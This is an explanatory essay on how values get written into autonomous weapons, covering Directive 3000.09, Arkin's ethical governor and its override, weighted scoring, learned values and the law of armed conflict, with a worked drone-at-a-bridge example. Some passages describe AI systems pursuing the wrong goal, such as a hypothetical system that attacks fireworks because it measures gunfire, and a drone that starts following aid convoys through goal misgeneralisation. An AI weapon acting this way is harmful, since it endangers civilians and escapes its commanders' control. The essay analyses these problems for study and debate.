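# Military Value Alignment for Autonomous Systems: Whose Operational Values Should an AI Weapon Follow?

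## Autonomous weapons and the values they are given

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armies have used crude versions for decades and are developing far more capable ones. All of them act on values people have given them, such as how sure the weapon must be of a target, how many bystanders it may endanger, and what it must never hit. A soldier can decide these things on the spot, but for a weapon that operates out of contact, someone has to decide them beforehand, in a form a machine can use. Military value alignment is the study of how to do that and whose values the weapon should follow.

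### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition comes from US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense, which has recently used "Department of War" as a second name (Congressional Research Service 2026). It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without an operator's input, even if an operator supervises it and could override it. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard view" in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and say that the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and scholars critical of the weapons also hold it.

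This definition is wide. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radar), missile interceptors and even landmines, and it requires neither artificial intelligence nor a lethal warhead. Some weapons that look far more advanced fall outside it. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, is semi-autonomous because a human selects the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. The drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the strike. The Department of Defense applies the directive to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

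Some dispute this definition. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and then announced that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry shaped the definition to fit the announcement. The ministry has since softened the wording. A group of government experts, meeting under a UN weapons convention, has now agreed on a definition close to the American one, but only for lethal systems, those capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood find this too wide as well, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. They also object that the standard definition includes combat dogs and arguably human soldiers. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues,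 2026) finds no universally accepted definition, but calls the directive's the most commonly cited. The wide definition is useful for discussing values because it makes clear that the problem is older than AI.

The directive's best-known provision requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It sets no minimum level. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He also said it was not a major change from the original 2012 policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed, but considered the result inadequate. American allies use similar language. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, cites the British phrase "appropriate human oversight"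 and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Deciding what "appropriate" means requires a judgment about values.

In June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to have become public by early October 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July by the law and policy forum Just Security, Tan (2026) argues for keeping the existing definitions and bringing them up to date.

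In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to fire at, but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and their orders on the use of force, whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That claim can only be about AI, because older interceptors have long selected and struck targets autonomously under the directive's definition.

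### Where values enter a simple weapon

The landmine is the simplest item on Lundgren and Wood's list. Its pressure fuze fires when the load on it exceeds a certain weight. A mine with a low threshold kills soldiers and children alike, while an anti-tank mine, which has a higher one, is not set off by people on foot but kills anyone who drives a tractor over it. Because the mine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, its designer has in effect permitted any number of civilian deaths, even if nobody wrote that down as a policy.

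A weapon with sensors and software has more settings, and at least four of them hold values. One is the identification threshold, the probability that a target is a legitimate one which the software must reach before the weapon may fire. It looks like an engineering parameter. But suppose that hitting a real target is worth *g*, that hitting civilians by mistake costs *c* on the same scale, and that holding fire counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the target is real, firing beats holding fire when

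*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

A threshold of 0.9 thus implies that a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99, perhaps only to reduce false alarms, gives eleven times as much weight to mistakes about civilians.

The weapon may also harm civilians when it has the right target. A designer can cap expected deaths among bystanders, but even the choice of an average matters. A cap of two deaths on average permits a type of strike that kills nobody nine times in ten and twenty people the tenth time. Someone who cares about the worst case would write the cap differently.

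The no-strike list names the places that the weapon may not attack. Hospitals are on it because the law protects them, and a power station may be on it because the government wants electricity to be available after the war. Mistakes in the list weaken this protection. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope for automated checks against public maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review.

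Finally, a rule for doubt determines what the weapon does when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. It might keep looking, return to base, ask an operator or hold fire. If no operator is available, the weapon follows its default. Holding fire by default shifts risk from civilians to the weapon's own side, while firing by default does the reverse.

### Law, orders, intent and conscience

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in which the Pentagon's research agency sought ways to measure how ethically autonomous weapons perform, supplies the term "military operational values" for what should govern such settings. It defines these values as the "principles, standards, or qualities" that people consider important and that guide what military personnel decide and do during operations. This definition describes what soldiers go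 by, but leaves open who has to consider a value important and whether they are right to. DARPA ties the values to military doctrine, international law, rules of engagement and any ethical standards that can be enumerated, and it counts adherence to the commander's intent as a key facet of the work. These can conflict, so it is useful to distinguish them.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. It binds both sides, whatever the merits of their cause. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

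- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter who has surrendered or lies helpless from wounds regains it.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. The comparison concerns what the attacker could foresee at the time, whatever happened afterwards. The law supplies no number for "excessive". An attack that kills civilians can be lawful, and one that kills very few can be unlawful if it gains next to nothing.
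- Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that keep the harm down, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Rules of engagement are a state's or command's orders on when and how its forces may use force. They cannot authorise anything illegal, and they are often stricter than the law. A command might require a second source of identification, or a general's approval for every strike near a town, and drop either requirement a month later.

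Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It gives soldiers a reason to act, while law and rules of engagement mostly set out what they may not do. Hepworth and colleagues take their account of intent from Australian doctrine, which treats it as a precondition of mission command, a style of command in which leaders state what they want and how much risk to accept, and leave subordinates to work out how to do it.

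Personal morality is what an individual soldier believes to be right. A soldier may decline a shot that the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent all permit, because there is a child at the window. Some of these beliefs are hard to list, so DARPA's scheme misses them. A weapon does not acquire this morality by default, and if a designer tries to build it in, the weapon gets the designer's idea of a good soldier's conscience.

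### The bridge case

An invented example, numbers included, makes it possible to compare the answers that these sources of values would give.

A commander wants to hold a bridge and has sent an armed drone with no radio link to watch the road. Its sensors pick up a truck nearing the bridge. The truck carries four fighters with probability 0.9 and four civilians with probability 0.1. The drone has three options.

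- Strike now. This kills 2 bystanders on average, on top of whoever is in the truck.
- Wait 90 seconds and then strike. This kills 0.2 bystanders on average, but there is only a 60% chance that the truck can still be stopped.
- Hold fire.

The wait thins out the bystanders. It does not show who is in the truck.

Each part of the example involves a different value. The 0.9 probability concerns distinction and how much certainty is enough. The 2 bystanders matter for proportionality, which also depends on the bridge's military value. The 90 seconds are a possible precaution, but one with a military disadvantage. The rules of engagement could settle the question if the command had banned all strikes near civilians. The commander's intent is for the bridge to hold.

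The commander, the designers and whoever wrote the rules exercise judgment over the use of force when they fix the drone's settings and send it out, but nobody does so when the truck appears. The directive leaves open whether this is an "appropriate" level of judgment. The White House memorandum uses two terms that help here. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which the commander cannot do without a link. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". In the bridge case, people can influence the drone only by steering it in advance.

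### Two questions

In AI alignment research, a system's *principal* is the person or body whose instructions and values it is designed to follow. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants, and *value alignment* if it acts on values that are right or justifiable, whatever its principal wants.

Suppose that the commander at the bridge cares about the bridge and not at all about the bystanders. A drone with intent alignment strikes at once, since waiting only lowers the chance of stopping the truck. A drone with value alignment might wait, or hold fire. The two come apart only because this commander is callous, and with a decent one they may well agree. Nor is intent alignment the same as obedience to the letter. If a decent commander had said "stop every truck" and a school outing came down the road, a drone that followed the words would fire, while one with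 intent alignment would try to spare the children, because the commander would want that. ("Try" matters too: a drone with the best of aims and a poor camera can still hit the wrong truck.)

The memorandum's concept of steerability is close to intent alignment because it is compatible with any objectives. However, the memorandum's definition of the chain of command requires that the people in it exercise authority to accomplish "a lawful objective". So even a document devoted to keeping weapons under command includes a standard that doesn't depend on the commander's wishes.

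This raises two questions that arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse: how to specify a machine's values, and who may specify them. Values can be given to a machine as rules, numerical weights, training examples or written instructions. Engineers could have a flawless method of loading values into the drone without knowing whether the commander had the right to risk 2 bystanders for a bridge. Even if it were settled who had that right, they would still have to work out how to turn "excessive" into software.

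The way a drone gets its values affects whose values it follows. If its caution depends on a threshold that the commander can read and reset before launch, the commander chooses how cautious it is. If it learned its caution from thousands of training examples, whoever selected those examples, probably a contractor's staff, made much of that choice years earlier and far from the fighting.

Who may specify an autonomous weapon's values is already a practical question. It underlies the 2026 dispute, recounted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), over whether the AI company Anthropic could keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons or had to allow any lawful use. There is a case for each of five sources of values for the drone at the bridge: the law, the commander, the state, the manufacturer, and the people outside the chain of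 command, including anyone standing near the truck.

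## Three ways to write values into a weapon

An engineer can give the drone at the bridge its values as rules it must never break or as a score it tries to maximize. The engineer can also let the drone learn its values from examples or from instructions in ordinary language. The same commander with the same wishes could end up with drones that behave quite differently, depending on the method.

### Rules the weapon must not break

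The best-known set of rules for an armed robot is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech developed from 2007. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 to the US Army Research Office, which funded it. The name comes from the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine from running out of control. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the chosen action is an attack, the governor allows it, changes it or blocks it.

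The governor uses a list of prohibitions, which describe when the robot must not fire, and a list of obligations, which describe when it must fire. Most of the prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict, and the obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement. Each entry is written as text for people and as a logical formula for the machine. When the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps.

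1. It turns the sensor data into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows firing) or "the target is near a hospital". It counts a target as identified only if the sensors' certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, the robot does not fire.
3. It checks the obligations. If none of them applies, the robot does not fire either.
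4. It looks for a way to carry out the attack with little harm. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, discards every release position that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage for the others. If even the best position would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, the robot does not fire.

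The third step is stricter than the law. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot should take a lethal action only when its orders require it, not whenever the law permits it. A robot with this governor therefore lacks a soldier's discretion to pass up a lawful shot. The advantage is that every shot can be traced to a person who wrote the order. Before a mission, the operator has to read the obligations on a screen one at a time, accept each one, and type their name to take responsibility.

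Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. One scenario re-enacts a 2006 event in which, according to the Associated Press, the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the kill zone, and the aircraft's software proposes to attack them, as it does with every enemy it identifies. But one of the prohibitions applies when "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark" is true, and a cemetery counts as a landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports which rule stopped it.

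In its readable form, this rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula sets a different and stricter rule by forbidding attacks on anybody near it. Translating one into the other required somebody to decide what distance counts as near. A radius of 20 metres would hardly protect the mourners at the edge of the cemetery, while a radius of two kilometres would give every fighter in a small town a place safe from attack.

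In a second scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. It permits the strike because of a table with five levels of military necessity, which allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team made up these entries for the demonstration and labelled them hypothetical, but any real governor would need a similar table, and that table contains the legal judgment of proportionality. The governor can calculate a good release point, but the harder part of that judgment is deciding whether the target is worth the deaths that no release point can avoid. Whoever fills in the table and assigns the target its level makes that decision.

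The governor starts its search with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable, so it never checks whether a smaller weapon would kill fewer people. In the simulation, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, and a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance. Starting with the bomb is defensible, but coding the search in that order is a judgment about how much risk to bystanders a better chance of success can justify.

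#### The override

The operator can overrule the governor. Arkin and colleagues describe an override as flipping a single variable, permission to fire, from no to yes or from yes to no. One person can stop an attack without explanation, but forcing one requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must also read and tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system reports the event to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues base this on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a statesman or soldier may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and must then carry the guilt. They do not recommend using the override, and suggest designers might be wiser to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

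Implemented literally, this flip could allow an attack that both the operator and the governor had rejected. Suppose an operator stops an attack and leaves the override on. If the governor then withdraws its own permission, perhaps because an ambulance has arrived, the override would reverse that decision and allow the weapon to fire. A real weapon would need separate switches for stopping and firing.

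Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the steam engine is a dangerously misleading comparison because Arkin overlooks a conflict of interest for the robot's designer and operator. The owner of a steam engine has every reason to leave the governor alone, since he does not want the engine to burst, but an army that is losing a battle may want very much to fire when the governor blocks it. The same army writes the rules and holds both keys, so better engineering would not remove the conflict.

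#### Does the governor know what it is looking at?

The more common objection concerns perception. The governor reasons from statements such as "this is a combatant", but relies on the robot's sensors to supply them. Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that machines would eventually be able to make such identifications in real combat. In the cemetery scenario, the simulation supplied them. The test therefore showed that the logic worked on correct inputs, which most critics had not doubted.

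Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants or ensure a proportionate response. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, spells out what they would have to do. A robot that hunts armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving, from many angles and in all kinds of light. It must also find and count the unarmed people nearby to estimate the harm. It would need to understand context too, because in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground, and a soldier lying unconscious may be hard to tell from one lying in ambush. Sparrow allows that computer vision may improve enough to make the recognition problems manageable, but he thinks that understanding context will take something close to human-level general intelligence.

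Sparrow also objects to the governor's underlying idea of ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Philosophers have not managed to reduce moral judgment to such rules, and he doubts that programmers will. This is a fair criticism of the word "ethical", but it applies less to what Arkin was trying to build, a machine that obeys its orders and the law of armed conflict.

Arkin largely agrees with his critics about how well robots perceive targets today. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists software that can discriminate between targets better among the "daunting problems remaining". But Arkin argues that the robot only has to be better than human soldiers, not perfect, and he gives several reasons to expect that it will be. A robot need not protect itself, so it does not have to shoot first when unsure. It can have sensors that see through walls,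 and can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It feels no fear or anger. It need not distort new evidence to fit earlier expectations, a human habit that Arkin links to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot on a team might also make soldiers behave better by reporting what they do.

He also thinks soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants or needlessly damaged property, and about 17% agreed with treating all non-combatants as insurgents.

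The survey is good evidence that soldiers' attitudes cause harm, and a machine without those attitudes would avoid some of it. It is much weaker evidence that a machine would correctly identify civilians. Even Arkin's first reason, that a robot can risk waiting when it is uncertain, helps only if the robot can detect its own uncertainty. Sparrow makes a similar point about robots that would call a human in difficult cases. If we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgments, we cannot trust it to identify which of them are unreliable. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), Arkin still hoped for fewer civilian casualties, and how well robots could follow the law compared with soldiers was still an open question.

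Sparrow concedes more than most critics do, accepting that robots might discriminate more reliably than people in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on air defences, where civilians are few and targets have distinctive signatures. But he rejects the comparison with soldiers as a moral standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because others kill three. In Sparrow's view, the comparison justifies the robot only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters. Many people will think that number matters a great deal, even if other things matter too. The bridge case, with a truck on a road near bystanders, differs from submarine warfare and is among those where Sparrow's doubts are strongest.

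### Scores to maximise

Rules deal badly with degrees. If a rule allows at most ten deaths, a strike that would kill eleven people is as forbidden as one that would kill a thousand, and a strike that would kill nine is as acceptable as one that would kill nobody. A weighted objective avoids this by giving every outcome a number. The weapon estimates how well each action does on each thing that matters, multiplies by weights and adds up:

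*score* = *w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂ + …

Each *u* measures one attribute of the action, such as military advantage or civilian safety, and each *w* is the importance of that attribute. The weapon takes the action with the highest expected score. A score like this is called a *utility function*. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rule-based ethics is concerned with the intrinsic morality of actions, while for a mathematical agent the utility function defines what benefit and suffering are.

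Leon Kester, Peter Werkhoven, Nadisha-Marie Aliman and colleagues have proposed ethical goal functions, which use this form to divide responsibility. People with the authority to speak for society, such as legislators, would write down in numbers what a system should value. Engineers would then build a machine that pursues those goals as well as it can. In principle, a parliament could double the weight on civilian lives without knowing anything about the software, and the engineers would have no say in the decision. Everyone could also see what weight had been chosen.

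A goal function is hard to write because it has to contain everything that matters, and the machine gives no weight to whatever is missing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical system built to reduce the enemy's presence, which its designers measure by how much gunfire the system detects. It starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. The example is crude, and a competent designer would have included the builders. But a real war contains far more things worth protecting, and an optimising machine will exploit omissions that a human operator never would.

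#### Can data supply the weights?

Somebody also has to choose the weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, ask whether a computer could do it. A commander might want software to test plans in so many simulated situations that nobody would have time to make an ethical judgment in each one. The paper proposes that people design the ethical measurements beforehand, the computer works out the weights, and people then choose among a few finished plans.

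They start from the idea that an attribute which hardly varies between options is little help in choosing among them. If two plans cost almost the same, cost is no help in deciding between them. They apply this to deaths as well, arguing that if casualties are high in every scenario, then "casualties contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight".

If both plans kill 50 people, the deaths indeed cannot settle which is better, but that is true at any weight, so no one has to lower it. The lower weight does make a difference when someone thinks of a third plan that kills only 10, because the computer then gives less weight to the 40 fewer deaths that make this plan better.

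In their worked example, Akay and colleagues rank two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. Each has a score for force protection, which roughly stands for the military advantage of attacking, and a score for proportionality. Scenario 1 averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and Scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. For data, they use 1,200 numbers drawn from a distribution instead of a real simulation. They then calculate weights by three methods.

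| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Score of Scenario 1 | Score of Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference from the other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first under two methods and Scenario 2 under the third. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection drops below 6/13, or about 0.46, so a fairly small change in that weight would reverse even the entropy method's result.

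None of the formulas measures importance. The entropy method calculates an attribute's variance in each scenario and measures how evenly the total is divided between the scenarios. The shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection, and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so this method gives the most weight to an attribute that varies by the same amount in every scenario. Akay and colleagues argue earlier in the paper that such an attribute should get little weight, so the formula seems to contradict their reasoning.

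When there are only two attributes, the method based on differences gives them equal weights for any data. If the entropies are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the raw weight of the first attribute is *e*₁ − (1 − *e*₂) and that of the second is *e*₂ − (1 − *e*₁), and both equal *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 1.

In the remaining method, a human expert estimates the shares in advance. An attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the estimate, regardless of how much the expert cares about that attribute. Here the expert's estimate of 0.7 and 0.3 for force protection was close, while the estimate of 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality was further off, so proportionality gets 93% of the weight. If the expert had estimated 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality, it would have had no weight.

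Akay and colleagues grant that their weights differ from subjective importance, and they conclude that the results show why human judgment has to be included. They defend the weights by assuming that the decision-maker has already approved the scale on which each attribute is measured, so that its range reflects how much the attribute matters. If so, the moral judgment is made when the scale is set, because someone has to decide whether a civilian death lowers the proportionality score by a tenth of a point or by five points. The calculated weights then distort that decision.

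So a tester can use weights derived from data to see which measurements distinguish between plans, if someone corrects the formulas, but the weights cannot represent moral importance, because how much something varies doesn't determine how much it matters. A civilian's life is worth no less in a war where many civilians die every day. This problem is more serious when a commander doesn't make the final choice, and Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could also use the method itself to derive the weights and then decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's estimate.

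### Values from examples and instructions

Both rules and scores require someone to think of the relevant situations in advance. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, uses this requirement to distinguish two ways of building a machine that behaves morally. Its designers can anticipate the possible courses of action, which requires a great deal of knowledge or a machine with a very narrow job, or they can build a machine that learns.

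He gives an example of a situation that is hard to anticipate, in which soldiers looking for an insurgent burst into a room and several children run towards them with knives. In a Sikh village, the soldiers may know that the daggers are religious symbols, and may see from the way the children run that they are playing. A programmer could add an exception for Sikh daggers, but another exception would be needed the next day. A machine that has learned from many thousands of situations has at least a chance of handling a situation that nobody listed.

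To teach a weapon this way, engineers could collect past or simulated situations, record what experienced officers decided in each, and adjust the software until it made similar decisions. With a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, they could also write the values down as instructions, such as "Keep the enemy off the bridge, but do not kill people who are just passing through." Today's models can work with such an instruction and explain why a tank in a playground is probably not a target, which no software could do when Sparrow was writing. Commanders already give orders in this form, so they would not have to learn to express their intentions as thresholds. Researchers can also steer a language model towards the judgment of a particular decision-maker.

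This kind of machine learning makes the weapon's values hard to check, which is why Arkin and colleagues kept it out of the ethical parts of their design. They quote an earlier argument by Matthias, later a critic of the governor, that people can always check and correct a machine's stored information as long as it consists of symbolic facts and rules. One component of their design can adapt, but it may change only the written list of constraints, and only between missions. The operator must be told of every change. In a neural network, the values are spread across the strengths of a great many connections, and, as Pfaff notes, no operator can analyse these as they could analyse code.

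A machine can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate data. Pfaff describes a tool that some American units in Iraq used to find the safest routes for convoys, based on reports of attacks. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so there were no recent attacks to record. The tool was rudimentary and its mistake was about facts, but a machine could make the same kind of mistake about values. If careful officers never strike near schools, their records contain no strikes near schools that went wrong, and a machine could learn from them that schools need no special care.

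Colijn and Podar describe a related failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system that did well in training pursues a different goal in a new setting. In their example, a surveillance drone assigned to track enemy movements begins to follow aid convoys. They add that a system can become less accurate as a war goes on, for example because uniforms change. Their conclusion that we cannot reliably control autonomous weapons goes further than their evidence, which consists of invented scenarios and general findings about AI. The mechanisms are still plausible, and an inspector can compare a list of rules with the new situation but cannot do the same with a network.

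Anyone can read written instructions, unlike learned values, but an instruction such as "avoid excessive civilian harm" does not specify how many deaths the model will treat as excessive. That depends on its training, so two models might act differently on the same sentence. Asking the model helps only to a point, because its answer is another output of the same network and may not match what it does in combat.

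Engineers can combine the approaches. A learned system could propose attacks, and a governor with a short list of fixed rules could block some of them. This is probably better than either approach alone, but the whole weapon still would not be open to inspection, because a modern weapon would also use a learned system to recognise its targets. "Never fire on civilians" is a clear rule, but the weapon would apply it only to people a neural network had classified as civilians.

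### The bridge case in numbers

To score the drone's three options, suppose that stopping the four fighters adds 10 points and each civilian death subtracts *c* points. The 0.1 chance that the truck holds four civilians adds 0.4 expected deaths to any strike, beyond the expected bystander deaths. If the drone waits, it can still stop the truck in 60% of cases, and it strikes only in those cases.

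| Option | Expected gain | Expected civilian deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 9 − 2.4*c* |
| Wait, then strike | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.36 | 5.4 − 0.36*c* |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drone strikes at once if 3.6 is more than 2.04*c*, which means *c* is below about 1.76. It waits if *c* is between about 1.76 and 15, and holds fire if *c* is above 15. Striking at once therefore implies that stopping the fighters is worth more than about 5.7 civilian lives, and holding fire implies that it is worth less than two-thirds of one. The choice depends only on the ratio between the value of stopping the fighters and the value of a civilian life. If the commander decides that the bridge is twice as important and raises the 10 to 20, both limits double, and a drone with *c* set at 3 switches from waiting to striking at once, even though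 *c* has not changed.

The drone could follow rules instead. With an identification threshold of 0.95, it always holds fire because it is only 90% sure of the truck, even if losing the bridge would mean losing the war. With a threshold of 0.85 and a cap of one expected civilian death per strike, the truck passes the identification test, but striking now would kill an expected 2.4 civilians, which exceeds the cap. Striking after the wait would reduce that to 0.6, so the drone waits if it has orders to stop the truck.

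The rules also imply a value for civilian lives, although nobody wrote it down. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. That is 190 points for four civilians, or 47.5 each, and a drone with *c* set at 47.5 would also hold fire. A threshold of 0.85 implies about 14 points each, at which the scoring drone waits. This agreement between the two methods depends on there being four people in the truck. The 0.95 threshold implies a value of 190 points per civilian if the vehicle might instead be a car with one civilian in it, but only 4.75 if it might be a bus with forty. A fixed threshold therefore gives each person less protection the more people a mistake would kill, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

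A drone that learned from examples has no *c* or threshold to look up. It still behaves as if it had a *c*, which testers could estimate by adding bystanders to a simulated road until the drone stopped firing. If the officers in its training examples struck at once in most cases like this one, the drone will probably do the same, as if *c* were below 1.76. With a language model, the decision depends on how many deaths the model treats as "excessive". Depending on the form, the value judgment is hidden in the threshold and the cap, the cost *c*, or the share of training examples in which someone fired.

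## Should the weapon follow the law of armed conflict?

The law of armed conflict is the most obvious source of values for an armed drone. Commanders already have to obey it, and the values of a drone that followed it would not depend on an engineer's conscience or a contractor's choice of training examples. The argument for using it has four premises.

1. The law of armed conflict binds every side in a war.
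2. States made it by a recognised process, which gives it an authority that no general's or programmer's opinion has.
3. It is definite enough for a machine to carry out.
4. A weapon that follows it acts rightly.

If all four premises are true, a lawful weapon is also an aligned one, which answers the question of whose values it should follow. The first two premises need some qualification, and the third and fourth face more serious objections.

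### Whom the law binds and who made it

Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Most of the detailed rules on attacks come from a later treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, which more than 170 states have joined, but not the United States or Israel. The core rules still bind both countries as customary law, which is unwritten and arises from what states do because they believe they are legally obliged to. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a list of 161 customary rules. Many of these also apply in civil wars, which make up most of today's fighting, as *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) points out, and they bind armed groups that have signed no treaty.

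The law of armed conflict does not bind weapons. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". The treaty places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in the bridge example means the commander who launched the drone. "The weapon follows the law" is therefore shorthand for saying that the weapon attacks only where a person with the same information could lawfully have attacked, and takes the precautions that person would have been required to take.

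*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the second premise, though it is about AI agents that work at a computer, especially for governments. Intent alignment lets a callous principal use a system for crimes. Value alignment prevents some of this, but the values usually come from the developer. The paper's example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and provoked complaints that a company's staff were imposing their politics on everybody. The law also constrains the principal, but no company chose it. People agree far more about what counts as law than about what counts as ethics. Legal rules also tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means.

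Much of the argument from legitimacy depends on domestic law. O'Keefe and colleagues claim the greatest legitimacy for law "in a republic", where elected bodies pass it and independent judges interpret it. No parliament can amend Additional Protocol I by itself. States negotiated and consented to it through a recognised process, but a government's consent confers less legitimacy than an electorate's.

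The point about courts transfers even less well. Judges seldom rule on a particular air strike, and when they do, it is usually years later. Until then, each army's lawyers interpret the law for their own side. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raises this worry about "any lawful use", the contract term the Pentagon wants from AI companies, because what the term allows depends on how the current administration understands its international obligations. Two governments could each program the same model of drone to follow the law and get drones that behave differently.

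### What "excessive" means

Some parts of the law are definite. For example, nobody may attack a soldier who has clearly surrendered, and the only difficulty for a machine is recognising the surrender. The proportionality rule is less definite because it prohibits "excessive" civilian harm without setting a numerical limit.

One reason is that lives and military advantage have no common unit, and another is that governments did not want a number. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* calls the weighing "difficult and subjective", and explains that states kept the word "proportionality" out of their treaties because it could suggest that a precise comparison is possible. Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, quotes these passages in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review of a book on machine learning. He adds that the United States has avoided committing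 to fixed criteria and weights to keep some legal and operational flexibility. A drone's designer has to give up that flexibility because software needs criteria and weights of some kind.

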